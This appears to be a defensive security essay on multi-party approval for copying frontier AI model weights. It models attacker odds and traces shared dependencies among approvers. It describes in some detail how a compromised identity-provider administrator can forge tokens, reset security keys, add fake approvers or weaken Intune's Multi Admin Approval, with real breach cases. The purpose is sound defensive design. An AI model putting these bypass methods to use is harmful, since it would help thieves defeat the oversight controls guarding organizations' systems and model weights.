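Requiring three approvals reduces the second part to about 0.1 percent and the total to 2.1 percent. Requiring four reduces the total only to 2.003 percent, so in this example the third approval is worth having but the fourth adds almost no protection. No quorum can bring the total below 2 percent, because that is the chance that the attacker captures the identity provider.

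Enlarging the pool of people entitled to approve makes it more likely that somebody is available, but every new approver gives the attacker another target. If any three of ten people can approve, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2.1 to 3.1 percent. If any two of twenty can, it is about 28 percent.

### Splitting the approvers between two providers

Suppose that three of the five approvers log in through one identity provider and two through another, and that each provider independently has a 2 percent chance of being captured. Splitting the approvers this way doesn't help if any three approvals are still enough. An attacker who captures the first provider gets three approvals, and one who captures the second gets two and needs only one more person. The attacker's chance of success is 2.4 percent, slightly higher than with one provider.

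The rule has to require approvals from both groups. Suppose it asks for two of the three people in the larger group and one of the two in the smaller. The attacker then has to defeat each group, either by capturing its provider or by compromising enough of its members:

larger group: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 2.7 percent

smaller group: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0975 = 11.6 percent

both groups: 0.0271 × 0.1156 = 0.31 percent

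This is about a seventh of the risk under the 3-of-5 rule, with the same number of people and approvals. About 60 percent of the remaining risk comes from one combination, in which the attacker captures the larger group's provider and compromises one person in the smaller group. The two people in the smaller group are therefore the best place to start reducing the risk further. Requiring both of them to approve would cut the total risk to 0.06 percent, but then either one's absence would block every request.

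The two groups will still have something in common. They may use the same laptop management software, or one administrator may be able to reset logins in both systems. If this shared dependency has a 1 percent chance of capture, the calculation becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0031 = 1.3 percent

About three quarters of the remaining risk comes from that one dependency. A designer who has paid for a second identity provider should therefore look for anything the two providers still share before adding a third provider or a sixth approver.

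Splitting the approvers into groups also makes requests slower. If each person is reachable 80 percent of the time, at least three of the five are reachable 94 percent of the time. The split rule requires enough reachable people in each group, which happens 86 percent of the time. Out of 40 requests a week, about six would have to wait instead of two. Barrett and colleagues list such delays among the drawbacks of multi-party authorization.

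Adding approvers can fix this with a modest reduction in security. If two of four people in one group and one of three in the other must approve, enough people are reachable 97 percent of the time. The attacker's chance rises to 0.54 percent, which is still about a quarter of the chance under a 3-of-5 rule with one provider. The table does not include the additional 1 percent shared dependency.

| Approvals required | Identity providers | Attacker's chance | Enough approvers reachable |
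|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | One | 24% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | One | 4.2% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | One | 2.1% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | One | 2.0% | 74% |
| Any 3 of 5 | Two | 2.4% | 94% |
| 2 of 3 and 1 of 2 | Two | 0.31% | 86% |
| 2 of 4 and 1 of 3 | Two | 0.54% | 97% |

### Which assumptions drive the result

With one provider and a quorum of three, the attacker's chance of success depends mostly on q. Doubling q roughly doubles that chance, while doubling p to 10 percent raises it only from 2.1 to 2.8 percent. The chance depends more on the approvers under the split rule, where doubling p raises it from 0.31 to about 1 percent. A developer that splits its approvers should therefore also spend more on protecting their accounts and devices.

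A developer could instead keep one identity provider and defend it better. If it reduced q from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the ordinary 3-of-5 rule would do about as well as the split rule, at 0.32 percent. That may be cheaper for a company that is good at running such systems. But a company cannot easily measure the chance of an attack it has not yet seen, so it would have difficulty knowing that q is that low. Splitting the approvers depends less on the accuracy of that estimate.

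A second provider may also be worse run than the first. In the example, though, the split rule stays stronger than 3-of-5 with one provider until each provider's capture probability reaches about 10 percent, five times the original figure.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that approvers are compromised independently. Suppose each of the five approvers still has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, but one percentage point of that comes from a flaw in the management software on all their laptops. Each person's risk is unchanged, but the chance of three or more being compromised at once rises from about 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, because the flaw would compromise all five. Any estimate of p should therefore separate the risks that affect one person alone from those that would affect several together.

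Approvers can also fail together even if no computer is compromised. A convincing false request will look equally convincing to all five approvers, so the chance of deceiving three may be close to the chance of deceiving one. Authority can have a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk, and they consider an approval system of little value unless people can refuse requests. A manager who supervises every approver is therefore a shared dependency.

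The reachability figures also assume that each approver's availability is independent of the others', but people in one office tend to sleep and take holidays at the same times. If five approvers live in one city, nearly all of them might be reachable at noon and none at 3 a.m. Spreading each group across time zones would help more than adding colleagues in the same building.

The arithmetic leaves out one benefit of a larger quorum. The more people an attacker has to approach, the more likely it is that an honest approver will notice something wrong and raise the alarm. But an attacker who goes through the identity provider may not have to approach anyone.

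### Matching the quorum to the action

The calculation gives the chance of a successful attack but leaves out what the attacker gains, which differs greatly between actions. One approval may be enough for a command whose total output is capped at a tiny fraction of the weights. In the example, the attacker has a 24 percent chance of getting that approval but would gain very little from it. Full copies, transfers to partners and key releases can each give an attacker the whole model at once, so they justify a split quorum and the longer wait.

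Granting a standing approval should also require several approvers, since a single decision may cover thousands of loads of the model weights. These decisions come up far less often than loads do, so the approvers can spend an hour on each one.

The two groups of a split quorum should contain people who notice different problems. RAND already asks at Level 3 that security staff review sensitive actions before they run, and accepts that this may cause significant delay. One group could consist of security staff, and the other of engineers who know the training and serving systems. The engineers can tell whether a copy is needed, while the security staff are better placed to judge whether its destination is safe.

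Changing the rules must require at least as much approval as the most protected action. Suppose copying the weights takes three of five approvals, but any two of the same five people can change the quorum. An attacker with two approvers can lower the quorum to two and then approve the copy. The attacker's chance of success is then 4.2 percent, although the written policy for copying still requires three approvals. Edits to the approver list, and any code change that could switch the check off, must also require at least as much approval as the most protected action.

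## How one compromised identity provider can supply every approval

When all the approvers share an identity provider, requiring more approvals cannot push the risk of theft below the chance that an attacker captures that provider. One administrator's account can be enough to capture it, without taking over its servers, because administrators can create users, reset logins and decide who belongs to which group. An attacker can use each of those powers to produce approvals.

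### From an administrator's account to a quorum

The most direct method is to forge the real approvers' login tokens with the provider's signing key. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens with a key that Microsoft used to sign logins for personal accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, its email service for businesses and governments accepted those tokens too. The group opened its targets' mailboxes, including those of senior US officials, without their passwords or security keys. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in its mailbox logs that June. A US government review reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

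An attacker may be able to sign in as someone else without stealing a key, because identity providers can delegate some logins to another provider and trust its signatures. Datadog Security Labs described how someone with a lesser administrative role in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, could register their own provider and sign in as certain Global Administrators, who hold the directory's most powerful role.

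An attacker can also impersonate approvers by resetting their credentials, without forging anything. According to SpecterOps, an Entra ID administrator with one particular role can set or reset any sign-in method for any user, including Global Administrators. If the approvers use hardware keys, an attacker with that role can register a new key for each of them. This is easier to notice than a forged token, since an approver whose own key stops working will probably ask why. But if access requires two approvals, the attacker needs only two resets and may finish before anyone asks.

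The attacker can also create a new account, add it to the list of approvers and log in with it, instead of using a real approver's account. An approval service can check that the requester and the approver have different accounts, but it relies on the identity provider to ensure that different accounts belong to different people.

Many services read their list of approvers from a group in the company directory. An attacker who can edit that group can add any account they already control, without creating a new one. If the administrators who manage the group can also edit the approval policy, an attacker with their access can instead lower the number of approvals required or exempt the action from approval.

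These methods leave different traces, so an alarm that goes off when somebody joins the approver group would catch an invented approver but miss a forged token.

### The attack on Stryker

Stryker, a US medical equipment maker, managed its employees' devices with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that can install software on laptops and phones, change their settings or erase them. On March 11, 2026, attackers used its erase command, called a wipe, on nearly 80,000 devices. According to BleepingComputer's *CISA urges US orgs to secure Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker breach*, a source familiar with the incident said the attackers compromised an administrator's account, created a new Global Administrator account and used the new account to carry out the attack. According to SOCRadar, the same source said the wipes took place between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC (1 to 4 a.m. in Michigan, where Stryker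 is based). That is an average of roughly 440 devices a minute.

Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. According to SOCRadar, Stryker has not publicly confirmed the whole sequence, so the detail about the new account comes from an unnamed source. The attack disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that Stryker told regulators it had a material effect on first-quarter earnings.

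If the source is right, the attackers created a powerful account and logged in with it, so they had already completed most of the steps needed to create a fake approver.

A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged US organizations to tighten control of Intune and similar tools. It recommended giving administrators only the permissions they need, requiring login methods that resist phishing, and turning on an Intune feature called Multi Admin Approval.

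### How Multi Admin Approval works

Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the feature. A company writes an access policy for one type of change, such as device actions or scripts, and names a group of approvers. A protected change then goes through three steps:

1. An administrator requests the change and gives a business reason. Intune holds the change.
2. A member of the approver group reads the request and approves or rejects it. Intune sends no notification, so for an urgent request the administrator has to contact an approver some other way.
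3. The requester returns and selects "Complete", and Intune makes the change. The request expires if nobody takes it further within three days.

Requesters cannot approve their own requests, even if they belong to the approver group. One approval from any other member is enough, whereas AWS's approval service requires at least two.

Device actions include wiping, so an approval policy could have covered the command the attackers used. The published accounts do not establish whether Stryker had such a policy. ProCircular, a security firm, assumes it did not and argues that, with one in place, the attackers would have needed a second privileged account. CISA addressed its advice to every US organization, so the advice does not show whether Stryker had a policy.

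### Can a Global Administrator approve their own request?

The day after CISA's alert, *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed* (McMurry, 2026) objected that the feature would not stop this kind of attacker. Someone with a Global Administrator's login can create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve their own request. McMurry, writing for the security company ThreatHunter.ai, estimated that this would delay the attacker by "maybe five minutes".

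Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, makes the same objection and concludes that the feature gives no protection against a compromised Global Administrator. Yet the article also says the feature would have stopped the Stryker attack. Both statements can be true only if the attackers lacked that role. Reinhard says they used stolen Intune administrator credentials, but BleepingComputer's source says they had a Global Administrator account. If the source is right, the feature would probably have slowed the attack without making it impossible.

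Microsoft's documentation supports the main part of the objection. A different administrator must approve even a Global Administrator's changes, but Intune distinguishes administrators by their accounts. To approve a change, an account must belong to the approver group and have permission to read the type of policy concerned. The group must also have an Intune role, but in a company that already uses the feature it will have one, and that role may give new members the reading permission too. The attacker may therefore need to do little more than add an account to the group.

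Multi Admin Approval doesn't guard that step. Microsoft lists eight types of change that the feature can protect, all inside Intune, including changes to Intune's roles and to the access policies themselves. The approver group, however, is in Entra ID. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026), a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, tells administrators to create it there. A Global Administrator can create a user in Entra ID or add one to a group, and neither action is on Microsoft's list. Microsoft describes no waiting period or extra check for a new approver. It presents the feature as protection against "a compromised administrative account", which is narrower than protection against a compromised directory.

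Less powerful administrators can often edit ordinary groups too, which is probably why Reinhard suggests a "role-assignable" group, which only a few powerful roles can edit. Fewer accounts can then change the group, but Global Administrators still can. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* lists adding the wrong accounts to the approver group as a risk, though this seems to be about mistakes more than attacks.

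Reinhard also wrote that a Global Administrator could edit the access policies directly. That looks wrong as a general rule, because Microsoft lists the policies among the things that need approval, but one of Microsoft's repair procedures leaves some doubt. A company can lock itself out by protecting role changes before it gives the approver group its role, because assigning that role then needs an approval that nobody can provide. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy that protects roles, wait three to five minutes and assign the role. The instructions mention no approval for the deletion. Anyone who relies on the feature should test whether Intune lets one account delete a policy without approval.

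Until June 2026, programs that contacted Intune under their own identity, instead of a person's, bypassed the approval step, so some attackers didn't need an approver. Microsoft then closed this gap, according to *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026). A company can still exempt a program if a second administrator agrees, but an attacker who has created a fake second administrator can also meet that condition.

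Multi Admin Approval is still worth turning on. It stops an attacker with one stolen account that can manage devices but cannot change the approver group, and it catches honest mistakes. McMurry also gives too little credit to CISA's alert, which put limited permissions and stronger logins ahead of approval. The alert draws on Microsoft (2026), which advises companies to end permanent administrator access and let staff activate a role for a limited time. Perez suggests one hour for Global Administrators, with approval from a small group of senior staff.

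These measures make the top role harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of capture in the earlier calculation, but they do little once an attacker has it. The people who approve the role's activation also log in through Entra ID, so an attacker who controls the directory can impersonate or replace them.

Microsoft restricts Global Administrators more tightly for access packages, which are bundles of permissions. In August 2024, it began to prevent them from bypassing the packages' approval rules (*Enforce policy approval settings for admins*). If an administrator doesn't meet a package's approval rule, a designated approver must now agree. How much protection this adds depends on whether the same administrator can choose the approver.

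McMurry would add an automatic cutoff that logs an account out everywhere if it wipes five or more devices within fifteen minutes. This might have saved most of the devices at Stryker, where the attackers were erasing hundreds a minute. It would help less with model weights, because one approved copy can be enough to steal them. A cutoff for weights would have to respond to earlier signs, such as a new member of the approver group or a new security key on an approver's account.

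### AWS's approval service and its emailed code

AWS protects the list of approvers better than Intune does. An approval team must approve any change to itself and, according to AWS's *Update an approval team*, every new approver must accept an invitation. An attacker who takes over the administrator's account therefore cannot add a second account and approve with it unless a quorum of the team agrees.

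When someone requests a protected operation, AWS emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to answer. Failing to answer counts as a rejection. The operation runs automatically once the last required approval arrives, with no final check, whereas in Intune the requester has to return and complete the change. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), a guide to the service in Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, the operations it covers concern access to isolated backups, so a developer could not simply turn it on for every copy of its weights.

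According to the same guide, all the approvers must log in through one instance of IAM Identity Center, so a customer cannot divide a team between two instances and require approvals from both. An attacker who can't change the team can still try to log in as its members through that shared system.

To reduce this risk, AWS strongly recommends connecting Identity Center to an external identity provider, so that Identity Center's administrators cannot change the approvers' passwords. In February 2026 it added an emailed code, which also guards against what AWS calls "credential resets or authentication endpoint modifications" by those administrators. An external provider alone was not enough, presumably because an administrator who can't reset a password could still change where Identity Center sends people to log in, and choose a provider that they control.

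The approver gets three attempts at the six-digit code, so someone guessing has about a three-in-a-million chance per code. In May, AWS (2026) applied the code to votes on its isolated backup vaults, with no setup required. AWS emails the code to the address registered for the approver in Identity Center, so attackers will probably target the email instead of guessing. The protection then depends on who can change that address and who can open the mailbox.

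AWS may already guard against changes to an approver's address. AWS's *MfaMethod* shows that it records whether each approver's code method is "in sync" with the identity source, and in AWS's *update_approval_team*, synchronizing these methods counts as an update to the team. Updates need the team's approval, so an administrator who changes an approver's address may not receive any codes until the team agrees. This is an inference, since neither source states it directly. A customer can test this by changing a test approver's address and seeing where the next code arrives.

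The mailbox is harder to protect, and following AWS's advice to use an external identity provider can make it harder still. If that provider also controls sign-in to the company's email, its administrators can log in as any approver and read the emailed code. Storm-0558 used forged tokens to open other people's mailboxes. The table assumes that Identity Center uses an external provider.

| What the attacker controls | Without the code | With the code, if the external provider also opens the mailbox | With the code, if the mailbox has a separate login |
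|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Center | Can probably impersonate every approver | Stopped, unless they can redirect the code | Stopped, unless they can redirect the code |
| The external identity provider | Can impersonate every approver | Can still impersonate every approver | Stopped, unless they also get into the mailboxes |
| The mail system alone | Cannot log in as an approver | Can read codes but cannot log in | Can read codes but cannot log in |

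The code therefore protects against a compromise of the external provider only if the customer gives the approvers' mailboxes a separate login. The mailboxes would still share a mail system and its administrators, but an attacker would have to defeat two systems instead of one.

An attacker could also exploit the recovery procedure. If too few approvers are active to meet the threshold, a customer can ask AWS to restore the team. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the request must include an updated list of approvers and a statement of the effect on the business. AWS reviews the case before it acts. An attacker who controls the identity provider could disable enough approvers to leave the team below the threshold, then submit their own list. Whether this works depends on how carefully AWS's staff check who is asking. AWS also describes a separate recovery organization, with an independent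 identity provider, for emergencies in which a customer's whole AWS organization is compromised.

### A method for tracing what approvers share

A designer can look for these weaknesses before an attacker does. The method needs only a spreadsheet and access to the company's settings:

1. Give each approver a row. Fill in the login they use, their device, their mailbox, how they recover a lost login, who administers their account and which network they work from.
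2. For every entry, write down who can change it and how that person logs in. Do the same for that person's login and device, and continue until nothing new appears.
3. Mark everything that turns up in more than one row.
4. For each marked item, work out how many approvals an attacker who controlled it could produce, and compare that number with the quorum.

The engineer from the opening example wants to copy a checkpoint to a second cluster and needs approval from two of five colleagues. That example specified how the colleagues log in, but not which devices they use or how they recover their accounts, so those details are invented here, though fairly typical. A "fleet tool" is software, such as Intune, that manages many devices.

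| Approver | Login | Device | Mailbox | Recovery route | Account administrators | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Company identity provider | Laptop in the fleet tool | Company mail | Help desk | Directory team | Head office |
| Security manager | Company identity provider | Laptop in the fleet tool | Company mail | Help desk | Directory team | Home, through company VPN |
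| Training engineer | Company identity provider | Workstation they manage themselves | Company mail | Help desk | Directory team | Head office |
| Serving engineer | Company identity provider | Laptop in the fleet tool | Company mail | Help desk | Directory team | Second office |
| Research lead | Company identity provider | Laptop in the fleet tool | Company mail | Spare security key in a safe | Directory team | Home, through company VPN |

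Some of the repeats matter much more than others. The approvers share a mail system, but nobody in this example approves by email, so an attacker who controls the mail can hide or fake notifications but cannot produce an approval. Likewise, if the approval service encrypts its traffic properly, an attacker on the office network can delay an approval but cannot forge one.

The fleet tool appears in four rows, so an attacker who controls it can install software on four approvers' laptops. The software can wait for each approver to log in and then approve the copy in their name, which would produce four approvals when only two are needed. A hardware key will not prevent this if the approval service accepts clicks from a browser that is already logged in.

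Step 2 of the method makes the result worse if the fleet tool also manages the directory team's laptops. An attacker who controls the tool can take over one of those laptops, act as a directory administrator and reset the training engineer's login too. The attacker can then supply all five approvals, and the training engineer's separate workstation adds no protection. An attacker who controls the help desk can do the same if its staff can reset a directory administrator's login.

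| Shared item | Approvals it appears to supply | Approvals after following the links |
|---|---|---|
| Company identity provider | 5 | 5 |
| Directory team (any one member) | 5 | 5 |
| Fleet tool | 4 | 5 |
| Help desk | 4 | 5 |
| Company mail | 0 | 0, or 5 if the help desk accepts an email as proof of identity |
| Networks | 0 | 0 |

Any one of four items can supply every required approval, and raising the quorum from two to five would not change that. The list should also include the approval service and the storage administrators. They don't appear in any approver's row, but they can release the checkpoint without any approval.

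The trace also shows that strengthening one entry in an approver's row can achieve nothing while another entry remains weak. The research lead's spare key in a safe is a good recovery route, but an attacker who controls the identity provider can register a different key for that account without opening the safe.

The same test works for a proposed fix, such as adding an emailed code like AWS's. The company identity provider can still supply all five approvals, because it also controls access to company mail. Moving the approvers' mail to a separately administered system would prevent this, as long as the provider's administrators can't redirect the codes. The fleet tool could still supply the approvals, since software on an approver's laptop could read the code from an open mailbox.

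The entries should come from system settings and logs, because people often don't know who can reset their accounts. Perez lists useful questions for each administrator account: whether it also receives email, whether its powers are permanent, and whether a known process created it or an attacker might have. The last question is also worth asking about every member of the approver group.

An attacker can also use a shared item to block approvals. If the developer's fleet tool had received the command that attackers sent at Stryker, four of the five approvers would have lost their laptops at once, and the developer might have turned to its emergency procedure. Perez therefore advises keeping at least one recovery workstation outside Intune and storing emergency credentials in a sealed envelope in a safe instead of in a password manager on a managed device. The emergency procedure needs its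 own row in the table because an attacker who cannot obtain two approvals may try to force the developer to use it.

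## Giving approvers separate ways to prove who they are

In the traced example, an attacker could supply every approval by taking control of any one of the identity provider, the directory team, the fleet tool or the help desk. A developer can close that gap with an independent verification path, which is a way to confirm who approved a request even when an attacker controls the main identity provider. Each available arrangement removes only some of the shared dependencies, so a developer guarding frontier weights will probably need to combine several.

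### Security keys that the approval service checks itself

One option is to take the identity provider out of the approval. When an approver joins, the approval service records the public half of a key pair whose private half stays inside the approver's hardware security key. For each request, the service sends the approver a new value to sign, called a challenge. The approver signs it with the device, and the service checks the signature against the recorded public key.

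Each approver signs with their own key rather than relying on a login token signed by the identity provider. An attacker who steals the provider's signing key, or resets every password in the directory, still cannot produce the approver's signature.

Google Cloud sells a service built this way. Its *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a cluster of hardware security modules (tamper-resistant machines that store encryption keys) reserved for one customer, whose administrators control it by quorum. One administrator proposes an operation, the required number sign challenges with their "control keys", and someone then carries out the operation within 24 hours of the proposal. Customers create the control keys outside Google Cloud, so Google never has the private halves.

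According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*, the quorum needs at least three members and at least two approvals, and nobody can change the number of approvals once the service is running. An attacker therefore cannot lower that number before approving the theft. Members still need ordinary cloud permissions, which may depend on the company's identity provider. But one person can upload signatures made by several others, so approvers are identified by their keys, not by the account that uploads the signatures. An attacker who controls the identity provider could propose an operation but would have no signatures to upload.

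The quorum covers administration of the modules but not everyday use of the keys inside them. A developer who wants several people to approve each decryption of the weights would have to build that separately. As an exception to the quorum, a single member can both propose and sign for the creation of a "trusted wrapping key", which can encrypt other keys for export. It works only on keys that the customer made exportable when creating them, so a developer should never make the key that decrypts its weights exportable.

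Other products keep single sign-on and add a security key that the provider does not check. Cloudflare's *Mind the gap* (2026) calls this a "secondary root of trust". In Cloudflare's version, which Cloudflare's *Independent MFA for Access applications* (2026) dates to April, users log in through the identity provider as usual. Cloudflare's access software, which sits in front of the application, then asks for the key. Cloudflare's *Independent MFA* describes several settings that decide how independent the second check really is:

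- One option lets Cloudflare accept the identity provider's statement that the user has already used a security key. With it turned on, an attacker who can forge tokens passes both checks at once.
- A successful check can stay valid for hours. For approvals, the company should set the duration to zero, which makes Cloudflare ask every time.
- Users need an existing key to add another, which stops an attacker who has only a stolen login. But administrators can delete a user's keys, after which an ordinary login is enough to register a new one. If those administrators log in through the same identity provider, whoever controls the provider may be able to replace every approver's key.

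Teleport's *Harden your Cluster Against IdP Compromises* covers a similar product for controlling access to servers. Teleport can require a fresh touch of a registered key for certain actions, including approving an access request. It can also require users to register their first key from a device the company already trusts, so an attacker who controls the identity provider can't simply create an account and register a key for it. Teleport also has exceptions. A company can let its identity provider handle some of the checks, and certificates created with the most powerful role directly on Teleport's server skip the check on administrative actions.

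*OpenPubkey: Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys* (Heilman, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the identity provider's token certifies a signing key held by the user, who can then sign individual requests. On its own, this would still let an attacker who controls the provider certify their own key. Heilman's claim that the provider is no longer a single point of compromise applies only when users also have multifactor authentication.

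All of these arrangements protect against stolen passwords and login tokens, provided the exceptions can't be used. They all still depend on the approval service, its administrators and, usually, the approvers' managed laptops. A security key signs whatever the computer sends it, so malicious software on an approver's laptop may be able to wait until the approver touches the key, then use that touch to approve a different request.

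### Google's confirmation from a phone

Google has tried to solve the laptop problem. Barrett and colleagues describe a method called three-factor authorization, which adds a second kind of device in case an attacker captures the workstations that all the parties share. A risky command goes through these steps:

1. An engineer sends the command from a managed workstation.
2. The production system holds the command until it receives a signed approval from a separate confirmation service.
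3. The confirmation service sends the request to the engineer's phone, which Google has locked down more tightly than a workstation.
4. The engineer reads the request on the phone and confirms it.
5. The confirmation service signs a statement that the phone displayed the request and the engineer acknowledged it. The production system can then run the command.

Barrett and colleagues found that people put up with restrictions on a phone that they would resist on a computer, such as a short list of permitted apps, extra network monitoring and access to only a few web addresses. Google reused the system that sends login prompts to Android phones. A company without such a system could build a simple web page for engineers to open on their phones.

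Three-factor authorization asks the person who sent a command to confirm it on a phone. This stops an attacker who controls every workstation, and so can send commands in anyone's name, but doesn't control the phones. It gives no protection against insiders by itself, because a dishonest engineer can confirm their own commands. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining it with multi-party authorization. A second person then also has to approve the request, on a simple web page, which stops an engineer acting alone. They consider this a very strong defense against most combinations of the two threats, with little organizational overhead.

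A dishonest engineer who can also run software on a colleague's workstation could still get a request approved by confirming it on their own phone and then clicking "approve" as the colleague. For model weights, it seems worth making approvers confirm on their phones too. This adds a few seconds to each approval, but controlling an approver's workstation would no longer be enough to forge one.

The phones and laptops may share a management tool, such as Intune, and an attacker who takes over that tool may control both. The confirmation service is another shared dependency, because it, and not the phone, signs the statement that the production system trusts. The service also has to know which phone belongs to whom. If it reads that from the company directory, a directory administrator could substitute their own phone for an approver's.

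### A second identity system for approvers

A company can also give its approvers accounts in a separate identity system that nobody else uses. AWS recommends this for recovering backups after an attack, in case intruders lock the company out of its own data. AWS argues that backups often share logins with the systems they are meant to restore, so one stolen credential can affect both.

The remedy is a second AWS organization, a separate group of accounts with its own administrators. The company connects an independent identity provider to it, creates an approval team there, and shares that team with the account that holds the backups. The backups sit in a vault that nobody can alter. If attackers take over the whole primary organization, the approvers log in through the independent provider and vote to open the vault to a clean account. AWS says this works even against an attacker with root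 access, the highest level of control over an account.

AWS advises using a different vendor for the second identity provider and putting only the approvers in it. A directory with ten users and no other applications gives an attacker far fewer administrators to deceive and connections to exploit than one that serves the whole company. AWS also warns companies to share the approval team in advance, because they may not be able to during an attack.

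The first assignment of a team to a vault needs no approval, although every later change needs the existing team's consent. An attacker who makes that first assignment could therefore choose their own team. AWS offers an optional policy that restricts which teams can be assigned to a vault. A developer storing weights should set that policy before creating the vault.

A developer would also have to change the purpose of the arrangement by requiring the second system's approval in addition to the first's. AWS's approval team opens an extra route to the backups while the normal routes stay open. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes this extra route as a critical "back door". It makes sense for recovery, where the concern is losing the data. But weights need protection from theft, and an extra route would give a thief a choice of two systems to attack.

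This setup still works even if an attacker takes complete control of the main identity provider. But the approvers may still use the same managed laptops for both systems. AWS also supplies both organizations and keeps all approval teams in a single region in Virginia, so a failure there could delay approvals everywhere.

### Requiring an approval from each system

In a mixed quorum, some approvers log in through one system and some through another, and a request needs at least one approval from each group. In the earlier calculation, splitting five approvers this way cut the attacker's chance of success to about a seventh. The benefit depends on giving the two systems different administrators.

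Fortanix, which sells software for managing encryption keys, supports part of this. According to Fortanix's *User's Guide*, an approval policy can contain several rules, each of which specifies who must approve and can require a security key. The customer chooses whether a request must satisfy "all" of the rules or "any". Anyone auditing such a policy should check this setting first, because only "all" requires a mixed quorum, and "any" lets an attacker target the easier group. Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy* gives exporting a key as an example of an operation the policy can cover. A developer could therefore require one engineer and one member of the security team to approve any export of the key that decrypts the weights.

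Under these rules, approvers from different groups may still log in through the same system. If the engineer and the security officer both reach Fortanix through the company's identity provider, an attacker who controls that provider can approve as both. Fortanix also lets a program count as an approver, which could be useful for automatic checks, such as whether the destination is on a list of permitted clusters. But whoever runs the program can approve in its name, so it should not be the only approver from one side of a mixed quorum.

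AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* specifies that Amazon's product accepts only one login system. With a product like this, a developer could run two approval services, each with its own login system, and configure the storage system to require approval from both. This is more work, but compromising one approval service would no longer be enough for an attacker to get the weights.

A mixed quorum, which requires approvers from both identity providers, still protects the weights if an attacker compromises one provider or one provider has a corrupt administrator. It does not protect them against an attacker who controls approvers' laptops in both groups.

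### Approval in person or by an outside custodian

For the rarest and most dangerous actions, approvers can meet in person. Each brings a smart card, the others check that the right person is holding it, and together they unlock the key. Phoeniqs, a Swiss-hosted key storage service, uses a similar process for setting up master keys. Customers create these keys, which are held on smart cards, in a formal "key ceremony" that requires a quorum.

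A remote attacker cannot attend such a meeting, whatever they control on the company's network. A phone call is a poor substitute. In 2023, attackers who broke into Retool, which makes software for building business tools, called an employee using a deepfake of a colleague's voice. The caller knew the office floor plan and coworkers' names. The employee grew increasingly suspicious but still read out a login code.

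In-person approval still depends on the room and the card reader. If the door system gets its names from the company directory, a directory administrator can let somebody in, though the other people present would probably notice a stranger. The bigger drawback is the time a meeting takes. That is reasonable for sending weights to a partner or changing the approval rules, but a lab that makes 40 copies a week would soon look for ways around it.

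An outside custodian, such as a law firm or an auditor, could hold one of the required keys and sign after doing its own checks. This safeguard would still work if an attacker took over every computer the developer owns. It would also help against orders from the chief executive, a threat Anthropic thinks developers will eventually need to withstand.

The custodian would know little about whether a copy was needed, and would have to ask someone at the company. If it called a number given in the request, the attacker could answer. The custodian would also be working for the company it was supposed to check. Barrett and colleagues raise this problem about outside auditors, who may want the company to hire them again. A custodian is therefore best used to confirm that the agreed procedure was followed, for example that two named employees appeared in person, rather than to judge the request.

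The table compares the arrangements with ordinary single sign-on on managed laptops, assuming that the company adds no other protection.

| Arrangement | Login | Device | Administrator | Supplier | Recovery route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys registered with the approval service | Separate | Usually the same laptops | Approval service's staff | Approval service and key maker | Separate if no ordinary login can replace a key |
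| Google's phone confirmation | Separate if the service keeps its own list of phones | Separate phone | Separate if another team manages the phones | Often the same management tool | Replacement phone, often through the help desk |
| Second identity system | Separate | Usually the same laptops | Separate if the company appoints different people | Different identity vendor; AWS runs both organizations in its own pattern | Separate unless resets go to company email |
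| Mixed quorum | Two systems, both needed | Usually the same laptops | Different for each system | Different identity vendors; often one approval service | Must differ between the systems |
| In person | Face and smart card | Machine in the room | Whoever runs the room | Card and reader maker | Spare card, handed over in person |
| Outside custodian | Custodian's own | Custodian's own | Custodian's staff | Separate | Custodian's own |

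### Two products with one reset

Systems bought from different vendors can still depend on each other, as the attack on Retool showed. Retool protected its internal administration tools with a private network, single sign-on and a further code. An attacker used a code obtained in a phone call to add their own device to an employee's account at Okta, the company's identity provider. The Okta account gave access to the employee's Google account, where the employee's authenticator app had been backing up its login codes, so the attacker got those too. Retool wrote that its multifactor authentication had "silently" become single-factor authentication. The attacker took over the accounts of 27 customers.

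Hardware keys would have prevented this attack, because they produce no code for an employee to read out or an app to back up. They would not have helped against a careless help desk. Clorox, the cleaning products company, alleges in a lawsuit that its contractor Cognizant reset passwords for an attacker over the phone without checking who was calling. According to SecurityWeek, Clorox says the staff also reset multifactor authentication for both Okta and Microsoft. If the allegation is true, using two products offered little more protection than using one, because the same help desk could reset both.

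*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) gives a way to score this. If a login needs several proofs at once, an attacker must obtain all of them, so the login is as strong as the strongest. If there are several alternative ways in, the attacker takes the easiest, so the account is as weak as the weakest. Suppose a password scores 1 out of 3, a hardware key 3, and a help desk that resets logins over the phone 1:

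normal login = max(1, 3) = 3

whole account = min(3, 1) = 1

A second account with the same help desk also scores 1. Requiring both accounts gives max(1, 1) = 1, so adding the second product does not raise the score. The paper gives recovery email addresses the lowest score by default because not every mailbox could be assessed. The same default is sensible for approvers' recovery addresses.

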